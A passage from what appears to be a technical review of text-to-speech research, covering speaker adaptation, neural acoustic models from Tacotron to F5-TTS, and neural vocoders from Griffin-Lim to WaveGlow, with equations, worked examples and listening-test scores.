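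The scores for the full data and the subset come from different listeners, so they are not directly comparable. Both tests used the same real recordings, yet listeners under 25 gave them 4.44 in the full-data test and 4.79 in the subset test. Bennett and Black suggest that real speech stood out more against the weaker voices built from the subset.

Intelligibility is less disputed. According to Tokuda and colleagues, listeners in the 2011 challenge understood a standard HTS system as well as natural speech. Zen and colleagues concede that even supporters of the statistical method thought the best unit selection sounded more natural than the best statistical speech.

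### Imitating a speaker from a few minutes of speech

A statistical voice is a set of numerical parameters, so changing the parameters changes the voice. Speaker adaptation starts with an "average voice" trained on many people and shifts its means towards those of a new speaker.

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation treats the average voice as a first guess and corrects it with the new data. If a state has mean μ₀ in the average voice, and the new speaker provides n frames of it with mean x̄, a standard form of the update is

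μ = (τ·μ₀ + n·x̄) / (τ + n),

where τ sets how much to trust the average voice. With τ = 10, a state with 30 new frames moves three quarters of the way to the new speaker, and a state with none does not move at all. A short recording leaves many states untouched, so the synthetic voice can switch between the new speaker and the average voice within a sentence.

Maximum likelihood linear regression (MLLR) avoids this by moving whole groups of states together:

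μ = A·μ₀ + b.

All the states in a group share the same matrix A and vector b, and the program chooses the values that make the new recording most probable. If the recording contains only some of the vowels in a group, A and b still adjust the others. With more data, the program can use smaller groups and capture finer differences.

Tokuda and colleagues report that a personal voice needs as little as five to seven minutes of speech, compared with the 10 to 40 hours that companies recorded for unit selection. Adaptation also made it easier to use speech recorded for other purposes. The average voice fills in sounds missing from the new recording, and Zen and colleagues report that the approach handled noise and changing recording conditions much better than others did. Still, as of 2013, no system in the Blizzard Challenge had matched real speech in both naturalness and similarity to the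 speaker.

### Neural networks replace the decision trees

Tokuda (2019), in *Statistical approach to speech synthesis*, dates acoustic models based on deep feed-forward networks to 2013 and those based on long short-term memory (LSTM) networks to 2014. A decision tree divides the training data, so two contexts in different leaves do not share a mean even if they have much in common. A neural network calculates the vocoder parameters from the same linguistic description, encoded as numbers, and the frame's position in the phoneme. Every training sentence adjusts weights that the network uses for all contexts. A feed-forward network handles each frame separately, while an LSTM carries information from one frame to the next. Both needed a separate model to predict durations.

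The review *Acoustic Modeling in Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis* describes the improvement of neural networks over HMMs as significant. Oversmoothing remained a risk, since a network trained on squared error also predicts averages. The sound still came from a signal-processing vocoder such as STRAIGHT, whose faults better predictions could not remove. In listening tests by Merritt and colleagues, speech rebuilt from the parameters of a real recording, without an acoustic model, still differed audibly from the recording.

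## Acoustic models: from text to mel spectrogram

The neural networks that replaced decision trees still depended on a detailed linguistic description of each sentence and a separate duration model. Wang, Skerry-Ryan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Tacotron* that such components take a lot of expertise to design, and that their errors can add up because engineers train them separately. They instead used a single network that turns letters into a spectrogram.

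An acoustic model has to determine timing (which frames belong to which sound) and delivery (which of the many correct readings to produce).

Tacotron learns from recordings and their transcripts. Its encoder turns each letter into a vector (a list of numbers), and its decoder produces the spectrogram from left to right. At every step, a mechanism called attention picks out the letters that matter for the next frames. In a plain version of this design, attention tended to get stuck on the same letters for many frames, which made the speech hard to understand. Producing several frames per step helped, probably because attention could then move on sooner.

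An older algorithm, Griffin-Lim, estimated the missing phases and produced the waveform. Native speakers gave Tacotron a mean opinion score of 3.82 on 100 new phrases. A statistical parametric system that Google was using in its products scored 3.69, and a system that joined recordings scored 4.09.

### Tacotron 2, step by step

*Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017) introduced Tacotron 2, which simplified the network and replaced Griffin-Lim with WaveNet, a neural vocoder.

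The encoder first looks up each character's embedding, a list of 512 numbers learned during training. Three convolutional layers then mix each character with its neighbours, two on either side per layer, so the result for a "c" can depend on up to six characters before it and six after. Finally, an LSTM runs over the sentence in both directions. The encoder's output is one vector hⱼ for each character.

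For each new frame i, attention gives every character a score:

eᵢⱼ = w · tanh(W·sᵢ₋₁ + V·hⱼ + U·fᵢⱼ + b).

Here sᵢ₋₁ is the decoder's state after the previous frame, and w, W, V, U and b are learned values. The location features fᵢⱼ summarise how much attention the characters around position j have already received. The scores become weights that add up to 1, and the weights produce an average of the character vectors:

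αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ), cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · hⱼ.

If the letters of "cat" have scores of 0, 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, and the decoder receives a vector that mostly represents the "a". Location-sensitive attention is named for its location features, which help it keep moving forward through the text and so make it less likely to repeat or skip part of it.

The decoder produces one frame of 80 values for every 12.5 milliseconds of speech. The previous frame first passes through two small layers called the pre-net, which sets a random half of its values to zero each time, even during synthesis. Shen and colleagues found this bottleneck essential for learning attention. This is probably because neighbouring frames are very similar, so without the bottleneck the decoder could do well in training by copying the previous frame and ignoring the text. Two LSTM layers combine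 the pre-net's output with the vector from attention, and a final layer converts the result into a frame. The decoder also outputs a stop token, which estimates the probability that the sentence is finished, and synthesis ends at the first frame where this exceeds 0.5.

After the decoder has generated all the frames, five convolutional layers called the post-net calculate a correction to add to them. The decoder can only use earlier frames, whereas the post-net can also use later ones. Without the post-net, the system's mean opinion score fell from 4.53 to 4.43.

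Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and recorded spectrograms, measured both before and after the post-net. It also uses teacher forcing, in which the decoder receives the real previous frame instead of its own prediction, to keep the predictions lined up with the recording. In synthesis there is no recording, so the decoder uses its own previous output, and an error in one frame can affect later frames.

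### How Tacotron 2 scored

Shen and colleagues trained the system on 24.6 hours of speech by one professional speaker. They tested it on 100 sentences that were not in the training data, and at least eight people rated each sample.

| System | MOS |
|---|---|
| Statistical parametric | 3.49 |
| Tacotron with Griffin-Lim | 4.00 |
| Joined recordings | 4.17 |
| WaveNet on linguistic features | 4.34 |
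| Tacotron 2 | 4.53 |
| Real recordings | 4.58 |

The confidence intervals for Tacotron 2 and the recordings overlap, but listeners slightly preferred the recordings in direct comparisons. The test sentences also shared words and patterns with the training data, which may have raised the scores. On 37 news headlines, Tacotron 2 scored 4.15 and WaveNet using linguistic features scored 4.14. Raters said that Tacotron 2 sounded more natural but sometimes had trouble with names.

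Much of the improvement over the first Tacotron came from the vocoder. When Shen and colleagues combined a version of their new acoustic model with Griffin-Lim, it scored only 3.94. The comparison with a WaveNet conditioned on linguistic features is better evidence for the acoustic model, because both systems used a similar WaveNet. The new system learned from plain letters and scored higher than the other, which needed elaborate text analysis to supply phonemes, durations and pitch.

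Shen and colleagues also checked another 100 sentences for errors. The most common problem was unnatural prosody, such as stress on the wrong word, which occurred in 23 sentences. Six sentences contained mispronunciations, one had a skipped word, and none had repeated words. The system also failed to stop correctly on the longest sentence.

### Explicit durations in FastSpeech

Attention is less reliable on unusual text. Ren, Qin and colleagues (2019) tested Tacotron 2 and Transformer TTS in *FastSpeech* on 50 particularly hard inputs, including single letters, repeated numbers and file paths spelled out letter by letter. Tacotron 2 skipped or repeated words in 12 of them. Transformer TTS, which also generates frames one by one but uses a different kind of network, did so in 17.

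FastSpeech made no such errors on these inputs. It replaces attention between text and speech with a duration predictor, which estimates how many frames each phoneme should last. A length regulator then repeats each phoneme's vector that many times. With four phonemes and durations of 2, 2, 3 and 1, the vectors h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ become

h₁, h₁, h₂, h₂, h₃, h₃, h₃, h₄.

This list has one entry per frame and keeps the phonemes in order, so synthesis needs no alignment step that could fail. Speaking speed is also easy to control by scaling the durations. Multiplying them by 1.3 and rounding gives 3, 3, 4 and 1, which slows the speech.

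FastSpeech can also compute every frame at once, since no frame depends on the one before. For clips of about 560 frames (6.5 seconds), Transformer TTS took 6.7 seconds to produce a spectrogram and FastSpeech took 0.025 seconds, which is 269 times faster. With the vocoder included, the speedup fell to 38 times, because the vocoder took most of FastSpeech's total time. Quality was nearly the same, with mean opinion scores of 3.84 for FastSpeech, 3.86 for Tacotron 2 and 3.88 for Transformer TTS.

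FastSpeech was complicated to train, however. It learned durations from the attention weights of a trained Transformer TTS model, by counting the frames in which each phoneme had the highest weight. It also learned from spectrograms generated by that model, which vary less than real ones and are easier to predict, but have lost some detail.

*FastSpeech 2* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2020) removed this teacher model and took durations from forced alignment, in which a separate program matches a recording to its transcript. On 50 clips aligned by hand, the phoneme boundaries from forced alignment were off by 12 milliseconds on average, compared with 20 for the teacher's. FastSpeech 2 learns from real spectrograms and adds two predictors, for pitch and energy (roughly, loudness). The model receives the pitch and energy measured in the recording during training and uses the predicted values during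 synthesis.

FastSpeech 2 trained in 17 hours, compared with 53 for the original FastSpeech. Its mean opinion score was 3.83, compared with 3.70 for Tacotron 2 and 3.68 for FastSpeech. When listeners compared FastSpeech 2 with a version that lacked the pitch and energy inputs, they rated that version 0.37 lower on a scale from −3 to 3. FastSpeech 2 generated speech 48 times faster than Transformer TTS, including the time taken by the vocoder.

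### Glow-TTS finds the alignment itself

*Glow-TTS* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2020) needs neither the teacher model nor the separate alignment program. Its decoder is a normalising flow, a network that can run in both directions. In training, the decoder converts each frame of a real spectrogram into a vector z, and the text encoder predicts an average vector μ for each phoneme. An algorithm called monotonic alignment search then finds the best match between frames and phonemes without skipping a phoneme or going backwards.

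With the settings that Kim and colleagues used, the best match is the one with the smallest total squared distance. The lowest cost of matching the first j frames to the first i phonemes is

C(i, j) = ‖zⱼ − μᵢ‖² + min( C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1) ).

The minimum is over two options, since frame j either continues the previous frame's phoneme or starts a new one. This is the same kind of search as the Viterbi algorithm in unit selection.

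Suppose two phonemes have averages of 0 and 1, and four frames have the values 0.1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9. Matching each frame to the nearest average would give the order first, second, first, second, which is impossible because the phonemes are spoken one after the other. The second phoneme can start only at frame 2, 3 or 4, which gives total squared errors of 0.47, 0.87 and 0.67. The search picks the smallest, so the phonemes last one and three frames. Training alternates between finding the best alignment and improving the network. A duration predictor learns from the resulting durations, so synthesis doesn't need the search.

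Glow-TTS produced spectrograms 15.7 times faster than Tacotron 2 on average. In a robustness test on passages from a Harry Potter novel, Tacotron 2's errors began to increase once the text exceeded about 260 characters, but Glow-TTS handled much longer passages. Glow-TTS had no such advantage on ordinary sentences, making four errors on 100 sentences averaging 60 characters, compared with three for Tacotron 2. The benefit of enforcing phoneme order is therefore clearest on long or strange text.

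### Why squared error blurs

Explicit durations don't solve the problem of delivery. Suppose a speaker says a word at 100 Hz half the time and at 200 Hz the other half, and the text gives no hint of which to expect. If a model guesses a pitch of g, its average squared error is

½(g − 100)² + ½(g − 200)².

If a speaker says a sentence at a pitch of 100 Hz half the time and 200 Hz the other half, a model that predicts a single pitch has the smallest average squared error, 2,500, when it predicts 150 Hz, a pitch the speaker never used. A guess of 100 or 200 Hz has an average squared error of 5,000, even though it is exactly right half the time. Absolute error doesn't solve the problem, because every guess from 100 to 200 Hz has the same average error, 50 Hz.

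The same averaging removes detail from a spectrogram. Ren, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Over-Smoothness in Text to Speech*, showed that the values in a mel spectrogram often cluster around several peaks, even for a single phoneme. They measured how sharply neighbouring values differ, so that a lower number means more blur:

| Source of the spectrogram | Sharpness | MOS |
|---|---|---|
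| Real recordings | 0.367 | 3.90 |
| FastSpeech trained on absolute error | 0.072 | 3.64 |
| Transformer TTS, frame by frame | 0.186 | 3.81 |
| FastSpeech 2 | 0.184 | 3.83 |

All the scores are for speech that passed through the same vocoder. Frame-by-frame generation and pitch inputs both help because they leave fewer possibilities to average. If the pitch was 200 Hz in the last frame, it is probably close to that in the next one, and a model that receives the pitch as an input doesn't have to infer it. But both models still had only half the sharpness of real speech.

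*VarianceFlow* (2023) points out that FastSpeech 2's pitch predictor also learns from squared error, so the one-to-many problem remains there. Ren and colleagues reduced it by predicting slow and fast pitch movements separately. This gave the pitch a standard deviation of 54.1, compared with 54.4 in real recordings and 42.3 when the model predicted pitch directly. That corrects the overall spread, but the model still has no way to choose between two equally likely readings. Oversmoothing is familiar enough that *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) simulates it to train a deepfake detector.

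### Sampling one version with diffusion

A model can avoid averaging the plausible spectrograms by picking one of them at random. Glow-TTS already did this by starting from random noise around the phoneme averages, and different noise produced different intonation. Diffusion models instead train on real spectrograms with varying amounts of added noise, and learn to estimate that noise. To synthesise speech, they start from noise and remove it in many small steps.

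In *Grad-TTS*, Popov, Vovk and colleagues (2021) introduced what they describe as the first diffusion-based acoustic model. Like Glow-TTS, it uses monotonic alignment search and explicit durations. The text encoder first predicts a rough average spectrogram, and the diffusion process starts from noise centred on that average, which made the task much easier. When both versions used ten diffusion steps, listeners judged the one that started from noise centred on zero to be worse in 94% of comparisons.

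The number of steps sets the balance between speed and quality. The real-time factor in the table is the number of seconds a system needs to produce the spectrogram for one second of speech.

| System | Real-time factor | MOS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-TTS, 4 steps | 0.012 | 3.96 |
| Grad-TTS, 10 steps | 0.033 | 4.38 |
| Grad-TTS, 1,000 steps | 3.663 | 4.44 |
| Glow-TTS | 0.008 | 4.11 |
| Tacotron 2 | 0.075 | 4.32 |
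| Real recordings | – | 4.53 |

Ten steps were enough to match Tacotron 2 at about twice its speed. Glow-TTS did worse than Tacotron 2 in this test, although Kim and colleagues had found it slightly better (4.01 against 3.88 for Tacotron 2). The two tests used different vocoders and different listeners, so neither ranking is firmly established.

### Flow matching takes fewer steps

Flow matching also turns noise into speech, but along simpler paths. Training draws a straight line from a random noise sample x₀ to a real spectrogram x₁ and picks a point on it:

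xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, with t between 0 and 1.

The network v receives this point and learns the direction of the line by minimising

‖v(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖².

To synthesise speech, the model starts from new noise at t = 0 and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction the network predicts.

This is a squared error, so the network still learns an average. The difference is that it averages again at every step, and the possibilities narrow along the way. Take the word that is equally likely to be at 100 or 200 Hz, and let the noise have a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 50. A perfect network would then point from the current value towards the average of the possible endings, weighted by how likely each one is given that value. Starting from 175, four equal steps go as follows:

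| t | Current value | Average of likely endings | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 175.0 | 150.0 | 168.8 |
| 0.25 | 168.8 | 158.3 | 165.3 |
| 0.5 | 165.3 | 177.2 | 171.2 |
| 0.75 | 171.2 | 200.0 | 200.0 |

The first step moves the value towards 150, the useless average of the two real pitches, 100 and 200. By the third step, 200 is clearly the more likely ending, and the value ends there. A start at 125 would end at 100, so the random starting point determines which real pitch the model produces. If the model took one step instead of four, it would produce the blurred average of 150 from any starting point.

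*Matcha-TTS* (Mehta, Tu and colleagues, 2023) compared a flow-matching model with earlier systems in one listening test. Each system received 800 ratings. All the systems used the same vocoder, and the real-time factors include its running time.

| System | MOS | Word error rate | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSpeech 2 | 3.29 | 4.18% | 0.010 |
| Grad-TTS, 10 steps | 3.49 | 3.44% | 0.049 |
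| Grad-TTS, 4 steps | 3.20 | 3.69% | 0.019 |
| Matcha-TTS, 10 steps | 3.84 | 2.09% | 0.038 |
| Matcha-TTS, 2 steps | 3.65 | 2.34% | 0.015 |
| Real recordings through the vocoder | 4.13 | 1.97% | – |

Matcha-TTS also has a different network from Grad-TTS, so Mehta and colleagues trained the Grad-TTS network with flow matching as well. At four steps its score rose from 3.20 to 3.57, which shows that the training method accounts for a good part of the gain. Mehta and colleagues warn that comparing their scores with those in other papers is unlikely to be meaningful. Grad-TTS with ten steps, for example, scored 3.49 in their test and 4.38 in its creators' own test.

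### F5-TTS gives up explicit durations

Matcha-TTS still uses monotonic alignment search and a duration for each phoneme. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *F5-TTS*, cite work suggesting that such rigid alignment makes speech less natural. Their model instead adds filler symbols to the text until it is as long as the spectrogram, and learns where each word belongs. Training hides 70% to 100% of a recording's frames, and the model fills them in from the text and any remaining frames.

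For synthesis, the user supplies a short recording and its transcript. For timing, the model needs only the total length of the new speech, which Chen and colleagues estimate from the number of characters. If a 3-second recording has a 45-character transcript, a new text of 90 characters gets 6 seconds. They trained the model on about 95,000 hours of English and Chinese speech, nearly 4,000 times as much as Tacotron 2 had. The new model's real-time factor is 0.15.

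Without explicit durations, alignment can fail again. Chen and colleagues found such failures in E2 TTS, an earlier model that uses the same filler symbols. They reduced the failures by processing the text separately before combining it with the speech. They also take smaller steps near the start of synthesis, when they expect the model to determine where each word goes.

### Acoustic models in 2025 and 2026

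*Prompt-Consistency Inference for Zero-Shot Flow-Matching Text-to-Speech Models* (Zadorozhnyy, Goksen and colleagues, 2026) states that many recent systems that copy a voice from a short recording use flow matching. On a standard English test, it reports a word error rate of 1.85% for F5-TTS with 32 steps. The newer ZipVoice had 1.70% with 16 steps, and a version of it trained to work with fewer steps had 1.59% with four. Real recordings had 2.14%, so by this measure the synthetic speech was at least as intelligible as the human speech.

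Researchers are also reducing the computation needed for each step. Many flow-matching models run the network twice per step, once with the text and voice sample and once without, and exaggerate the difference so that the speech follows the text and sample more closely. *Towards Flow-Matching-based TTS without Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) builds on F5-TTS and changes the training target so that the second run is unnecessary.

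Explicit durations remain useful for controlling timing. *Synthesizing the Lombard Effect* (2026) uses Matcha-TTS to imitate how people speak in noisy places, including their slower pace, and adjusts the timing through the durations of individual phonemes. Some systems still generate speech one piece at a time, though many of them now predict discrete audio codes instead of mel spectrograms.

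## Neural vocoders before GANs

Many waveforms fit the same mel spectrogram, so a vocoder has to supply suitable phases and restore the detail within each band, such as the separate harmonics of a voice. In a common setup, it has to produce 256 audio samples for each frame of 80 mel values.

### The Griffin-Lim algorithm

The first Tacotron used an algorithm that Griffin and Lim published in 1984. The algorithm needs no training, but it works from a linear spectrogram, which keeps all the frequencies of the Fourier transform instead of grouping them into mel bands. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, a linear frame had 1,025 values, compared with 80 for a mel frame.

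Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm* explains that the missing phases can be estimated because neighbouring windows overlap and so share some of the same sound. If each window covers 1,024 samples and starts 256 samples after the previous one, each sample falls in four windows, and the right phases give it the same value in all four.

The algorithm starts with the target magnitudes S and random phases. It converts this spectrogram Y into a waveform, computes the spectrogram of that waveform, keeps the new phases and puts the target magnitudes back. It then repeats the process:

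Y ← S · e^(i·angle(F(F⁻¹(Y)))),

where F converts a waveform into a spectrogram and F⁻¹ does the reverse. Each round brings the overlapping windows closer to agreement. Wang and colleagues found that about 30 rounds were enough for Tacotron. They also raised the predicted magnitudes to the power of 1.2 first, which turns a ratio of 10 between two magnitudes into a ratio of about 16. This reduced the artefacts, probably by making the harmonics stand out.

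The algorithm can get stuck on wrong phases that further rounds do not improve. In Aalto University's demonstration, it recovers a high-pitched tone fairly well but fails on a low-pitched one. *Phase reconstruction from amplitude spectrograms based on von-Mises-distribution deep neural network* (2018) lists extra reverberation and "phasiness" (a smeared, hollow sound) among the effects on speech. Predicted spectrograms are harder still, because there may be no waveform with exactly those magnitudes. *Deep Voice 2* (2017) reports that even minor noise in a predicted spectrogram caused noticeable errors.

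Three listening tests suggest that Griffin-Lim produces much worse speech from mel spectrograms than from linear ones. Shen and colleagues tested Griffin-Lim and the neural vocoder WaveNet on linear spectrograms predicted by a version of Tacotron 2. Griffin-Lim had a mean opinion score of 3.94 and WaveNet 4.51. In *WaveGlow*, Prenger, Valle and Catanzaro (2018) gave Griffin-Lim the full linear spectrograms of real recordings, and it scored 3.82, close to the 3.89 of a WaveNet given only mel spectrograms. In *MelGAN*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2019) tested both on mel spectrograms of real recordings, and Griffin-Lim scored 1.57 and WaveNet 4.05. The three tests used different listeners and different versions of WaveNet, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in *MelGAN*. Griffin-Lim has no learned model of speech to help it restore the detail that mel bands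 remove.

The algorithm is still useful as a component. *GLA-Grad++* (2025) uses it to guide a diffusion vocoder.

### WaveNet predicts one sample at a time

Van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, trained a neural network at Google DeepMind to generate the waveform directly. It treats the probability of a waveform x₁, …, x_T as a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁).

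Each factor is the probability of one sample given all the samples before it. The network calculates a probability for every possible value of the next sample, and the program draws one value at random according to those probabilities.

WaveNet predicts a probability for each possible value of the next sample, which avoids the averaging that makes squared error unsuitable for waveforms. Suppose the next sample is equally likely to be 0.2 or −0.2. A network trained on squared error would predict 0. WaveNet gives each value a probability of one half, and the program picks one at random. Later predictions take that choice into account, so the phase stays coherent.

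A 16-bit sample has 65,536 possible values, too many for the network to handle easily. Van den Oord and colleagues reduced them to 256 with mu-law coding, a method from telephony. For a sample x between −1 and 1, it computes

f(x) = sign(x) · ln(1 + 255·|x|) / ln(256)

and rounds the result to one of 256 evenly spaced levels. The logarithm gives quiet sounds finer steps. Samples between 0 and 0.01 cover only 1% of the positive range but get about 23% of its levels, while those between 0.5 and 1 get about 12%.

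### Dilated convolutions

Predicting a sample requires many earlier samples, because one cycle of a 100 Hz voice lasts 160 samples at 16,000 samples per second. WaveNet uses causal convolutions, which combine each sample only with earlier ones. If each layer combined two adjacent values, ten layers would cover only 11 samples.

Dilated convolutions cover more audio samples by skipping values. The first layer combines values one step apart, the next combines results two steps apart, and the distance doubles with each layer up to 512. A result depends on four samples after two layers and 1,024 after ten, which is 64 milliseconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second. WaveNet repeats this block of ten layers, and its text-to-speech versions covered 240 milliseconds.

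Each layer passes its values through a gated unit:

z = tanh(W ∗ x + V·h) · σ(W′ ∗ x + V′·h).

The asterisk stands for the dilated convolution, and W, W′, V and V′ are learned weights. The tanh function produces a value between −1 and 1, and σ produces a gate between 0 and 1 that scales that value. If the value is 0.8 and the gate is 0.1, the result is 0.08.

The extra input h controls what the network produces. To set the voice, h can be a code for the speaker's identity that stays the same throughout. Van den Oord and colleagues trained one network on 44 hours of speech by 109 people and could select any of their voices this way. The network also reproduced the sounds of their breathing and mouth movements, and the acoustics of the recordings. Without text as input, it produced smooth speech made of invented words.

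For text-to-speech, the conditioning input h changes over time. This WaveNet's inputs were F0 and linguistic features, such as phonemes, stress and position in the phrase, rather than mel spectrograms. Separate models predicted F0 and phoneme durations. A version without F0 sometimes stressed the wrong words, perhaps because its receptive field of 240 milliseconds was too short to capture the melody of a sentence.

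### WaveNet's listening test

Van den Oord and colleagues compared WaveNet with two older kinds of system, all using the same 24.6 hours of English and 34.8 hours of Mandarin recordings. Paid native speakers rated 100 sentences that were not in the training data. The researchers discarded ratings made without headphones, roughly 40% of the total.

| Speech | English MOS | Mandarin MOS |
|---|---|---|
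| Statistical parametric (LSTM) | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| Joined recordings | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Real recordings, 8-bit mu-law | 4.46 | 4.25 |
| Real recordings, 16-bit | 4.55 | 4.21 |

In English, WaveNet halved the gap in listener scores between the best earlier synthetic speech and 16-bit recordings, from 0.69 to 0.34. Listeners preferred WaveNet to concatenative speech 49% of the time, preferred concatenative speech 20% of the time, and had no preference in the rest. Some of the remaining gap may have come from mu-law coding, which also seemed to lower the score of real English speech slightly.

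### From linguistic features to mel spectrograms

Tacotron 2 turned WaveNet into a vocoder in the usual sense by replacing the linguistic features and F0 with a mel spectrogram. This made a long receptive field largely unnecessary. Shen and colleagues' full 30-layer network covered 256 milliseconds and had a mean opinion score of 4.53, while a 12-layer network that covered only 10.5 milliseconds still scored 4.48. They suggest that the mel spectrogram already captures the slower patterns of speech. Some dilation was still necessary, because a 30-layer network without it covered only 2.5 milliseconds and scored 3.93.

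The spectrograms used to train the vocoder also affected speech quality. When given Tacotron 2's predicted spectrograms, a WaveNet trained on such predictions scored 4.53, while one trained on spectrograms of real recordings scored 4.36. The predicted spectrograms were smoother than real ones, and the WaveNet trained on real ones had not learned to produce good speech from them.

### Fast training, slow generation

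During training, the whole recording is available, so the network can predict sample 6,000 at the same time as sample 5,000, using the real samples before each. During synthesis, it must generate sample 5,999 before it can predict sample 6,000.

Kumar and colleagues found that one implementation generated about 79 samples per second on a graphics processor (GPU). At that speed, generating one second of audio at 22,050 samples per second takes about 280 seconds.

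Better programming made WaveNet faster. For each new sample, a simple program recalculates many earlier results, which takes 1,023 steps in a ten-layer block. *Fast Wavenet Generation Algorithm* (Paine, Khorrami and colleagues, 2016) stores those results, which leaves one step per layer, or ten for the block. *Efficient Neural Audio Synthesis* (Kalchbrenner, Elsen and colleagues, 2018) describes a GPU program written specially for WaveNet that reached 8,000 samples per second. That was 100 times faster than Kumar and colleagues' figure, though on different hardware, but only a third of the speed needed for live speech at 24,000 samples per second.

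### WaveRNN does less work per sample

Kalchbrenner and colleagues found that much of the delay came from starting operations on the GPU rather than from arithmetic. Each start took 5 microseconds, and WaveNet needed at least 60 operations in a row for each sample, so the starts alone took at least 300 microseconds per sample. This limited an ordinary program to about 3,300 samples per second.

WaveRNN still generates samples in order but needs only five sequential operations for each. Its single recurrent layer carries a summary of past samples forward, so it does not need many layers to use earlier audio. It also splits each 16-bit sample into a coarse and a fine 8-bit part. The value 30,000, for example, is 117 · 256 + 48, so its coarse part is 117 and its fine part is 48. The network predicts the coarse part first and then the fine part, choosing from 256 values each time instead of from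 65,536.

WaveRNN produced 96,000 samples per second, four times real time, when the whole process ran in a single GPU program. Its mean opinion score was 4.37, compared with 4.51 for WaveNet, but 800 direct comparisons showed no significant difference. *Pretraining Strategies, Waveform Model Choice, and Acoustic Configurations for Multi-Speaker End-to-End Speech Synthesis* (2020) cites another comparison in which WaveRNN was significantly worse in some cases, possibly because of differences in the open-source code.

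To run the network on phones, Kalchbrenner and colleagues gradually set the smallest weights to zero during training, so that the program could skip them. A network of 1,536 units with most of its weights removed worked much better than a 224-unit network with the same number of weights and none removed, scoring 4.39 against 3.73.

A version of WaveRNN for phones could produce an estimated 30,000 samples per second on one common phone processor and 20,000 on an older one, so only the newer chip could generate speech in real time. When listeners rated each version separately, the phone version scored 4.33, almost the same as the full WaveRNN. When they compared the two directly, however, they rated the phone version 0.40 lower on a scale from −3 to 3.

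### Parallel WaveNet learns from a slower network

Another solution is to generate all the samples at once. Van den Oord, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Parallel WaveNet*, used a network that starts with a random number zₜ for every sample and computes

xₜ = zₜ · sₜ + μₜ,

where the scale sₜ and shift μₜ depend only on the earlier random numbers. Since all the random numbers are available at the start, the network does not have to wait for earlier samples.

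Training such a network directly on recordings would be slow. To calculate the probability of a real recording, a program would have to recover the random numbers behind it one by one. Van den Oord and colleagues instead trained an ordinary WaveNet, the "teacher", and used it to train the parallel network, the "student". This is called distillation. The student generates a waveform, and the teacher computes the probability of every sample in it at once, which WaveNet can do quickly for a finished waveform. The student's loss is

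D = H(S, T) − H(S).

The first term is low when the teacher assigns a high probability to the student's waveforms. The second term, the entropy, measures how varied those waveforms are.

Without the entropy term, the student would learn to produce near silence, because it would be trained only to output the most probable waveform. In a steady hiss, for example, each sample might come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0. The most probable value of every sample is then 0, so the most probable waveform is silent, even though a real hiss is audible.

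The full loss alone did not produce natural speech, so van den Oord and colleagues added other losses. One matched the average energy at each frequency to that of real speech, which helped prevent whispering. Another used a phoneme classifier to penalise bad pronunciation. With only the energy loss added, listeners preferred the student to joined recordings in 60% of comparisons and preferred the recordings in 15%. Adding the pronunciation loss changed these figures to 66% and 10%.

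On the same GPU, the teacher generated 172 samples per second and the student more than 500,000. Both scored 4.41, compared with 4.21 for the original WaveNet. Van den Oord and colleagues attribute the improvement to higher-quality audio, with 24,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample. But the new system was also trained on 65 hours of speech instead of about 25, so the cause is not certain.

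The faster model made WaveNet practical for products. In *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant*, van den Oord and Walters (2017) announced that the new model was generating the assistant's US English and Japanese voices and took 50 milliseconds to produce one second of speech. However, training was more complicated, with two networks and several losses to balance.

### WaveGlow runs one network in both directions

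Prenger and colleagues removed the need for a teacher network with WaveGlow, a normalising flow like the decoder of Glow-TTS. WaveGlow learns to turn recordings into random-looking noise, then runs in reverse during synthesis to turn noise into speech.

The difficulty is to make every layer reversible. WaveGlow processes samples in groups of eight and splits each group into halves, a and b. It leaves a unchanged and uses a and the mel spectrogram to calculate a scale s and a shift t for the other half:

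b′ = s · b + t.

To reverse the layer, the program recalculates s and t from the unchanged a and computes b = (b′ − t) / s. If b is 0.3, s is 2 and t is 1, then b′ is 1.6, and (1.6 − 1) / 2 gives 0.3 again. The calculation of s and t can be as complicated as necessary, because the program never has to reverse it. WaveGlow uses eight dilated convolutional layers to calculate them. Another reversible step mixes the values before each split, so that the same ones are not always left unchanged.

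Because the network is reversible, training can maximise the probability of real recordings directly. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of that probability is

−‖z‖² / (2σ²) + Σ log s + Σ log |det W|,

where z is the noise that the network computes from the recording, σ is the assumed standard deviation of the noise, and the matrices W do the mixing. The first term rewards small values of z. The other two stop the network from simply shrinking everything to zero.

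WaveGlow generated about 520,000 samples per second on a GPU, roughly 24 times real time. Its mean opinion score was 3.96, compared with 3.89 for an open-source WaveNet and 4.27 for real recordings. Prenger and colleagues call the differences between the vocoders only weakly significant and consider speed and simple training WaveGlow's main advantages.

### Quality, speed and size

WaveGlow was simple but large, with 88 million parameters, about three and a half times as many as WaveNet. Kumar and colleagues report that it took a week of training on eight GPUs to get good results for one speaker. It was fast only on a GPU. On a single CPU core, it produced about 1,600 samples per second, one-fourteenth of the rate needed for live speech.

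WaveRNN could be made small enough to run on a phone, but listeners could hear the loss in quality, and each sample still depended on earlier ones. Parallel WaveNet matched its teacher's quality at high speed but was difficult to train. None of these models combined WaveNet's quality with a small network, parallel generation and simple training.

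## MelGAN: training a vocoder against discriminators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce waveforms that a second network cannot distinguish from real recordings. It needs neither Parallel WaveNet's teacher network nor WaveGlow's reversible layers.

### Inaudible shifts and squared error

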